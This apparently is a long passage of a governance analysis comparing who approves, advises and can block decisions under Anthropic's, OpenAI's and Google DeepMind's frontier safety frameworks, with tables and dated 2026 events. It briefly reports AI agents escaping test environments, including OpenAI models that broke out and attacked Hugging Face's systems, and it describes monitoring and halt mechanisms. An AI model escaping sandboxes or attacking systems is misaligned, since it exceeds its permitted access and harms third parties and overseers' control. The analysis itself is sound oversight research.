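Under the revision, no one gained or lost the right to approve any of the five decisions in the tables above, and the LTBT still can't block a release. It did gain more notice, better evidence, and control over the choice of outside reviewers. Those tables don't include that choice, so a table for Anthropic needs an extra row.

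Version 3.1 changed how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. The changelog lists this change, but Anthropic's policy page described only two clarifications, one about the threshold for automated research and one about the company's freedom to pause, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" gave the feedback. By version 3.4, the company "will solicit comprehensive internal feedback", with no requirement that it come from people other than those who write the reports. The change is small because the reviewers only advised, but it removed a guarantee of some independence.

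Version 3.4 narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic used to promise it to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a minimally redacted copy. The company explained that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control, especially as its workforce grows. That is plausible, but the policy also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. Fewer employees can now do so, and the policy doesn't specify who selects them.

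### How much judgement the AI research threshold requires

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model crosses this threshold when it can do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. On its policy page, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

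Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Two executives who trusted subjective assessments less could have decided that the company had not shown enough. The practical difference would probably have been modest in this case, because crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

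Version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 and the level above it with a single threshold, which Anthropic has since redefined twice. Under version 3.4, the company meets the threshold if it has models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For that, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

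The doubling test depends on the company's judgment. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means it grows 81-fold, as much as it normally would in two years. To apply the test, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, and then decide what is plausible, what is substantial and what seems likely.

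The events of 2026 show how much informed people can disagree about such a test. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

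METR read the private version of the report and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

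METR also studied Anthropic's progress up to late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a combined capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

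Some of this disagreement comes from timing, since the August report covers July and Cotra was writing in November. But the estimate is 1.9 and its interval includes 2, so a careful person could answer either way.

### Who decided in November 2026?

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus discussed the same threshold. Zinner traces how that passage changed. On November 2, Anthropic amended the prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had determined it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall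 rate of progress".

Zinner points out that the two judgements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows both, since the company may "expect" a doubling as well as observe one.

It's much less clear who made these two judgements. The passages Zinner quotes attribute both to Anthropic as a whole and name no officer or committee. The policy provides only part of the answer.

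| Date in 2026 | Determination | Decider under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross AI R&D-4 | CEO and RSO, by name (version 2.2) |
| August | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 | CEO and RSO, when they approve the Risk Report (version 3.4) |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold | Nobody by name; the RSO approves deployment decisions (version 3.4) |
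| November 10 | Anthropic has met the threshold, on expected progress | Nobody by name (version 3.4) |

The CEO and RSO may well have made the November determinations too, and directors may have known about them, but the policy didn't require either. Its rule on telling the board and the LTBT applies after the executives approve a Risk Report, but the November 10 determination appeared in a prospectus. Version 2.2, by contrast, specified who was supposed to decide.

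The answer affects what Anthropic must do next. The company's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and outside review of its Risk Reports. But the detailed rule requires outside review only when a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold without naming any model that did. Someone could argue that the next report therefore needs no outside review, or that skipping the review would defeat the rule's purpose. The RSO is responsible for interpretation and would probably settle the question.

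Version 3.2, released in April 2026, changed no thresholds, but it lets the LTBT request an outside review whether or not any model counts as highly capable. A second body can therefore request a review even when it is unclear whether a model meets that threshold.

The same phrase appears in Anthropic's conditional promises to delay. If the company has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy doesn't assign anyone to decide whether the evidence about competitors is clear. In November, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

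### What outside evaluators gained

Outside evaluators gained a good deal of access to Anthropic in 2026, but no right to approve, block or reverse a decision. Even in the policy's formal outside review, reviewers comment on the company's reasoning, note disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk, but the company has no duty to follow their advice. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT and asks for comments within 30 days, so the CEO and RSO have usually decided before the comments arrive. The company hopes to change the process so that outside reviewers finish before the board and the LTBT look at the report.

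The terms of METR's work improved over the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

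METR got far more access for its work on AI acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

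Anthropic warned on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Because the warning came before METR published, the timing doesn't show that METR forced the announcement. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, as an adviser's can. But if Anthropic had disagreed with them, METR could only have published its view, with the company's redactions.

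The LTBT has the most power over outside review, since it chooses whether to request a review and must approve the reviewers. The policy also lets any one of the RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT declare that a report is significantly redacted. The others can't overrule that declaration, which makes a review easier to trigger.

### How authority can move without a revision

In versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4, the CEO and RSO propose amendments to the policy, the board approves them, and the LTBT only has to be consulted. The board could therefore take back everything that version 3.2 gave the LTBT, even if every trustee objected. The LTBT's main protection is its power to elect a majority of the directors, which comes from Anthropic's corporate structure and is outside the policy's control.

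The October prospectus set out that structure. Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* that the LTBT elects most of the board, while a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The LTBT's power has no end date but can be amended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT.

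Suppose they used that power to let the LTBT elect only a minority of directors. The text of the policy would stay the same, still requiring the board to approve amendments after consulting the LTBT. But the LTBT could no longer replace a majority of directors who voted to weaken its rights. In the authority table, the only change would be in the last column, which shows who appoints and dismisses the people who approve. There is no sign that anyone plans this, but knowing that others can overrule them could still affect how firmly trustees act.

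Authority can also shift when founders leave, because they lose their special vote if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their share. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic after that, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees would gain much more influence over the board that approves changes to the policy, without any vote on whether they are the right people to have it.

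Anthropic would miss amendments to the LTBT's powers and the departure of founders if it asked a screening question only about revisions to its safety framework. It would have to ask the same question about those events too.

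## OpenAI: the advisory group, the chief executive and the board

At OpenAI, one person makes most decisions about a model, whereas at Anthropic two executives share them. Both published versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework give final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or anyone the chief executive designates. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has also overseen these decisions since 2024, and its strongest powers come from outside the framework.

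### The 2023 beta

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on December 18, 2023, a month after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days to a largely new board. The framework gave that board the right to reverse safety decisions, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

Under the beta, a Preparedness team ran the capability tests, kept a scorecard of each model's risk before and after safeguards, and sent a monthly report to the SAG, the chief executive and the board. If the report made a case for action, the SAG assessed it. Its chair then sent the case to the chief executive with a draft of possible next steps, and shared it with the board. The chief executive decided, and the board could reverse the decision or require a different course.

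| Decision (beta) | Proposes | Advises | Approves | Receives notice | Can reverse | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | Preparedness team | SAG | CEO or designee | Board | Board | Board gets documents without asking |
| Safeguard decision | Preparedness and other relevant teams | SAG | CEO or designee | Board | Board | Board gets documents without asking |
| Deployment decision | Preparedness team | SAG | CEO or designee | Board | Board | Risk after safeguards must score "medium" or lower |
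| Interpreting the framework | Not stated | Not stated | CEO or designee, by default | Not stated | Board | None |
| Amending the framework | Any team | SAG | CEO or designee | Board | Board | The case must include evidence for and against |

The table has no column for blocking because the beta gives nobody that right. It allows the chief executive to decide without the SAG so that the group can't "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, but a release goes ahead if directors do nothing.

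The SAG was also not fully independent of the chief executive, who appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board and chose each year whom to reappoint. The chair made any final decisions the group needed, including what to advise the chief executive.

The beta's worked examples leave unclear whether the SAG only advises or can also decide. In one, limits on deployment and stronger security apply once the SAG's chair accepts evidence that a model has reached "high" risk in persuasion, before the chief executive has agreed. In the other, about cyberattacks, the limits apply once both the SAG and the chief executive agree. If a chief executive took two weeks to consider a finding and then rejected it, the limits would apply during those two weeks under the first example but not under the second.

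### What version 2 changed

Appendix B of the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers decision-making. OpenAI updated the thresholds, risk categories and governance rules in the same revision.

| Decision (version 2) | Proposes | Advises | Approves | Receives notice | Can reverse | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | Unnamed staff, in a Capabilities Report | SAG, which makes its own determination first | CEO or designee | SSC | Board | SSC has "visibility" and can require reports |
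| Safeguard decision | Unnamed staff, in a Safeguards Report | SAG | CEO or designee | SSC | Board | SSC has "visibility" and can require reports |
| Deployment decision | Not stated | SAG | CEO or designee | SSC | Board | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Interpreting the framework | Not stated | Not stated | SAG, on whether a model is covered; otherwise CEO or designee | Not stated | Board | CEO can decide without the SAG |
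| Amending the framework | Not stated | SAG | CEO or designee | SSC | Board | Review at least once a year |

The main approver is the same in both tables, and only the wording changed. The beta made the chief executive or a designee "the default decision-maker on all decisions", while version 2 makes that person responsible for "making all final decisions". Version 2 adds that these include accepting leftover risk and approving a release, but "all decisions" already covered both. Version 2 keeps, almost word for word, the rule against filibustering and the board's power to reverse a decision or require another course. The chief executive still approves amendments on the SAG's recommendation. The board can presumably still reverse amendments, because they go through the standard process, but neither version requires its consent.

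Version 2 dropped the promise to consult the board about appointments to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Consultation gave directors little power, but it let them object if the group was being filled with people who depended on the chief executive.

Directors and employees also lost some automatic access to information. Under the beta, the board received documents "without needing to proactively ask", along with the monthly report. Under version 2, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can require reports. Directors can still get the documents if they suspect a problem, but are less likely to see them otherwise. The beta made reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions, whereas version 2 lets employees request a summary.

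Version 2's list of responsible parties omits the Preparedness team, which supplied most of the evidence under the beta. Someone still has to compile the reports, but the text doesn't specify who.

The SAG gained the right to make the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also gained the right to approve the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. The thresholds are based on these descriptions, so this approval gives the group some influence over what counts as dangerous. But its say over coverage may be weaker than it looks, because the chief executive has the authority to make "all final decisions". If the SAG found that the framework covered a model and the chief executive disagreed, each could claim the final say.

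It is similarly unclear who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The main text has the SAG "determine" that a model has crossed one and then recommend safeguards, while the introduction allows leadership to approve or reject the SAG's recommendations. This could mean that the SAG settles the finding and the chief executive decides only what to do about it, or that the chief executive makes the final decision on both. The table follows the second reading because Appendix B gives the chief executive all final decisions, and OpenAI described the SAG's work the same way when it announced the new version.

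Version 2 also left more to the same approver's judgment. Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk scored "medium" or lower when staff reran the capability tests with safeguards in place. Version 2 calls that method flawed and instead makes release depend on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably an improvement, because monitoring and restricted access can stop people from misusing a dangerous ability that the model still has. But "sufficiently" is more open to interpretation than a test score, so the chief executive's own view of acceptable risk now counts for more.

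A new rule on competitors also doesn't require any additional person's agreement. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, an argument of this kind can require the approval of the board and the LTBT.

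Version 2 comes with a list of twelve key changes. The governance entry describes a clarification of the process and explains what the SAG does, but doesn't mention that the consultation was dropped or that the board no longer receives documents automatically. As with Anthropic's version 3.0, readers have to compare the texts to find these changes.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he sat on the committee that oversaw his own decisions.

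That arrangement ended in September 2024, when OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In an update for the Paris AI summit the following February, OpenAI (2025) listed oversight of major model releases among the committee's duties.

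Version 2 of the framework came out two months after that update and doesn't mention the power to delay. Under Appendix B, the SSC can review decisions and the board can reverse them. Unlike a delay, which comes before a release, a reversal may come too late to help. An authority table based on the framework alone would have left out the power to delay, which OpenAI had announced seven months earlier.

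The committee's powers grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to block the change. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta set similar ones in a memorandum of understanding with the company.

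Under these conditions, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even where the framework's thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings, but must not be a member of the company's board. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints and can remove those directors.

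Under these terms, the SSC can now block a deployment decision, which fills the empty column in OpenAI's authority table. OpenAI made this change without editing the Preparedness Framework.

### Authority fixed outside the framework

A right that exists only in the framework is fairly easy to remove. The chief executive approves amendments, so he or she could approve one that weakens the SAG, and the change would stand unless the board reversed it. The SSC's power to halt a release is harder to remove, because OpenAI promised it to two public officials who can go to court if the company breaks that promise. The rest of Appendix B, including the SAG's right to make recommendations, doesn't have this protection.

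The committee's power to halt a release also doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a threshold. Even if it agrees with the SAG and the chief executive that a model is below "Critical" and has good enough safeguards, it can still stop the release by applying its own cut-off for acceptable risk.

But a release doesn't need the SSC's approval, so it can go ahead unless the committee steps in. The members are part-time directors who learn about a model mostly from company briefings, which makes it easier for management to keep real authority over releases despite the committee's formal right to stop them. It is hard to tell how this works in practice. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

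The restructuring also made it unclear which board can reverse a decision. Version 2 gives that power to "the Board", but since October 2025 the Foundation and the company have each had a board. The phrase more naturally refers to the Foundation's board, since the SSC belongs to it.

Courts could also make decisions about OpenAI's safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* appeared alongside news that Bonta had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped testing environments. He is asking for a court order requiring safeguards, which would bind the chief executive, the SAG and the board.

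### The Deployment Safety Board disputes

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it set up a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review powerful models before release. The companies didn't publish rules on which releases needed the Deployment Safety Board's approval. People later disagreed about several versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023.

The first dispute concerned a test in India. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article came out, the company confirmed that Bing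 had run small tests with an early version of the model. It said the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

Hagey (2025) described two more disputes in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, didn't need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he hadn't said that.

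OpenAI has interpreted these events differently. In March 2024, it published the conclusions of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. That finding concerns the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval.

Some of this is a dispute about who told the truth. Clearer rules can't prevent that, but they would have made the claims much easier to check. No public rule defined a release, so Microsoft could treat a small test as something short of one. Nothing public specified whether a test had to wait for the joint board's approval or could start before it. A single remark about what the lawyers thought could have determined whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed at all.

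Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework handles this better. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, significant agents that only staff use, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. When coverage is unclear, the question goes to the SAG. A chief executive who wanted to exempt a model like GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have to get the SAG's agreement or openly decide without it.

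### A second framework with no named approver

In May 2026, OpenAI added another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and a public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

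The new Frontier Governance Framework refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment. It is unclear whether California's 30-day rule on material modifications would cover a change to that appendix. If OpenAI rewrote Appendix B so that the head of product approved every release, the text of the Frontier Governance Framework would not change. A regulator could argue that the appendix counts as part of the framework, but OpenAI could argue that it had modified only a voluntary document.

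The new framework's section on amendments, titled "Update and approval process", does not specify who approves them. The SAG, executive leadership and the holders of five named posts, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose updates. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates then go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

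### The Preparedness team in July 2026

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the report, the company had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

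OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated The Next Web's article on August 18.

In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but the accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. The important questions for decision authority are who now writes the Capabilities Report and whether anyone looks at all the risks together. Version 2 warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods could get around OpenAI's safeguards, and so weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an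 autonomy specialist could each find their own results tolerable and miss this combined risk.

A shared manager might well catch it, so the arrangement isn't necessarily worse. Specialists may also run better tests when they work beside researchers in the same field. But the head of safety would have a lot of influence over what the SAG sees. Under version 2, the SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". If that leader is the head of safety, one person manages the people who produce the evidence and helps oversee how the company uses it.

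OpenAI could make this change without revising its framework because in April 2025 it had removed the name of the team responsible for the reports. The beta assigned the scorecard, the forecasts and the monthly report to the Preparedness team, so breaking up that team would have left the document visibly wrong. Version 2 doesn't name the staff who compile the reports, so it stays accurate however OpenAI organizes them. A reviewer in 2025 could reasonably have dismissed the removal as a minor edit.

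### The rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. OpenAI said which safeguards it wanted to cover but not who would make or approve decisions under the new version.

In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training. By early December, there was no sign of a published replacement for version 2. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI still rated its new models in mid-November as "High" or "Critical", the levels that version 2 defines. Version 2 therefore seems to have remained the public text on who decides while OpenAI made its most consequential decisions under it.

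### Who determined that Astra was Critical?

In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. If a model did reach Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The framework's appendix on safeguards covers only the High level.

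Astra reached the threshold before OpenAI published an update. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On September 1, it confirmed the finding and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. By then, the evidence of Astra's capabilities was strong. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and in expert-led tests it had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

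| Announcement in 2026 | Decision | Decider in the announcement | Decider under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Critical capability can't be ruled out | "us" | SAG first; CEO or designee has the final say |
| September 1 | Astra meets the Critical threshold | "we" | SAG first; CEO or designee has the final say |
| September 1 | Astra's safeguards are sufficient for release | "we" | SAG recommends; CEO or designee decides |
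| September 1 | A large training run restarted on August 28 | "we" | CEO or designee |

Neither announcement mentions the SAG, the SSC or the chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained the finding to journalists, but this doesn't show that she made the decision. The SAG probably assessed Astra, as version 2 requires, and the SSC may have reviewed the release. If everyone followed the framework, Altman or someone he designated made the final decision.

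Who decided may not have mattered much for the threshold itself, since most competent people would have reached the same answer from results like these. It mattered more for the rule on halting development, which OpenAI had to interpret in August. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. It also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, for longer. It restarted that run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

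Someone had to decide that this was consistent with "halt". OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't apply until it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. It could also argue that its new security requirements were the Critical standard the rule required. On a stricter reading, a company that can't rule out Critical capability should act as if the model has it, and OpenAI should have written the standard into the framework before training continued. Both readings fit the text, but they lead to different decisions about the company's largest planned training run. Version 2 assigns the SAG only the question of which models the framework covers, so the chief executive had to decide this one by default.

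Version 2 was even less help with decisions about monitoring. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but the framework didn't assign anyone in particular to check that judgment.

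### Reviews between research, staff use and release

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave some of its staff a right to stop work in progress. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Work should therefore stop when the teams are unsure, whereas under Appendix B a release goes ahead unless the board or the SSC steps in. OpenAI didn't explain what happens if the research team wants to continue and the security team doesn't, or who may restart the work.

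By November, OpenAI had made some of these stops automatic. EconoTimes reports that if a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for anyone. A tool called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. Output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI has held models back several times. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

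The November rules also require a safety review when a model moves from research to use by employees, and another when it moves to release outside the company. EconoTimes doesn't identify the reviewer and mentions the SAG only as the body that handles disagreements about whether to disclose a safety incident. Appendix B would put the SAG and the chief executive in charge of the review before a public release. Appendix B would also cover some internal uses, since the framework applies to significant agents that only staff use. For other moves from research to staff use, the reviewer could be the SAG, the head of safety or the team that built the model.

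OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one part of that first review. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use. An evaluation can block a model only if nobody can easily waive a bad result. It is only advisory if the head of the project waiting for the model can waive the result. If only the head of safety can, that person has a veto over internal deployment, which neither version of the Preparedness Framework gives to anyone.

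## Google DeepMind and other developers: named, unnamed and delegated deciders

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, doesn't identify who approves a release, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both do, though some details are unclear. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has required someone inside the company to approve the release of a model that reaches a threshold. Only one of the framework's four versions names any councils, and that version doesn't specify which of them approves a release.

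### Four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) did not name a decider. If a model reached the early-warning level before its safeguards were ready, "we" would pause deployment or development, or take extra precautions such as more precise tests. Google DeepMind was still exploring when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies". The company described the framework as exploratory and planned to put it into practice by early 2025, so it may not yet have worked out who would decide.

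Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) introduced two approvals. The first is for a response plan, which staff write when test results suggest that a model may soon reach a threshold. The plan can include pausing deployment or development. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve it. The framework's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

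The second approval comes before general release. Staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and "the appropriate corporate governance body" must find it adequate. That body may be one of the three councils, but the text doesn't identify it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, uses the same phrase. It credits five people with developing the new version and nine with leading the work, but is less specific about who makes decisions under the framework.

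The words "and/or" could mean that all three councils must approve or that one approval is enough. Suppose each council, like the reviewers in the earlier calculation, wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time and makes independent errors. If all three must approve, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of unsafe models get through. If a team can go from council to council until one approves, 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 49% do. The gap would be smaller for real councils that read the same reports, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

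Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, removed all three names. It no longer assigns anyone to approve response plans, and the passage about those plans no longer mentions putting a model on hold. It also no longer assigns the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company carries out the framework. An "appropriate governance function" now judges the safety case. The change from "body" to "function" may allow one person to decide, because a "body" suggests a group that meets, whereas a "function" could be a department or one manager.

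The same revision required approval for more decisions. Version 2.0 required it only for general release, while version 3.0 requires it for any external release of a model that has reached a threshold for misuse or AI research. If the threshold is for AI research, large internal deployments need approval too. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" also review updates to the framework, but the text doesn't require their approval.

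Version 3.0 also gave the decider more room for judgement. In version 2.0, the lower threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 gives no figure, and it lets the decider consider what other companies' models can already do. At Anthropic, an argument based on other companies' models can require approval from the board and the LTBT, but at Google DeepMind the unnamed function can accept it on its own.

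Readers had little help in spotting these changes. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They described its new threshold for manipulation and its wider use of safety cases, but did not mention that it removed the councils. The framework's section on past changes lists only the dates of earlier versions.

### What the governance section in version 3.1 settles

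Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a three-sentence section on governance. According to the section, responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns. It doesn't identify anyone who holds these responsibilities.

A GovAI researcher who reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed much of it but found this section thin. Readers can't tell from it who makes each decision, how staff escalate a concern, whose objection would stop a release, or how the company settles disagreements between teams. The researcher also noted that the document now refers to Google, not Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 had placed two of its councils in Google DeepMind and one in Google, so it is now harder to tell which company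 decides.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, noting that it was still unclear which internal body was responsible. It gave OpenAI the more specific advice to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Critics could object to that particular right because OpenAI had published it.

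Version 3.1 changed who decides what in other parts of the document. It added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe risks. A model that reaches one now needs the governance function's approval before an external release, so the function decides about more models than before. A footnote also lets the function waive the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, when it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

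| Decision | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | "We" | "We" | "We" | "We" |
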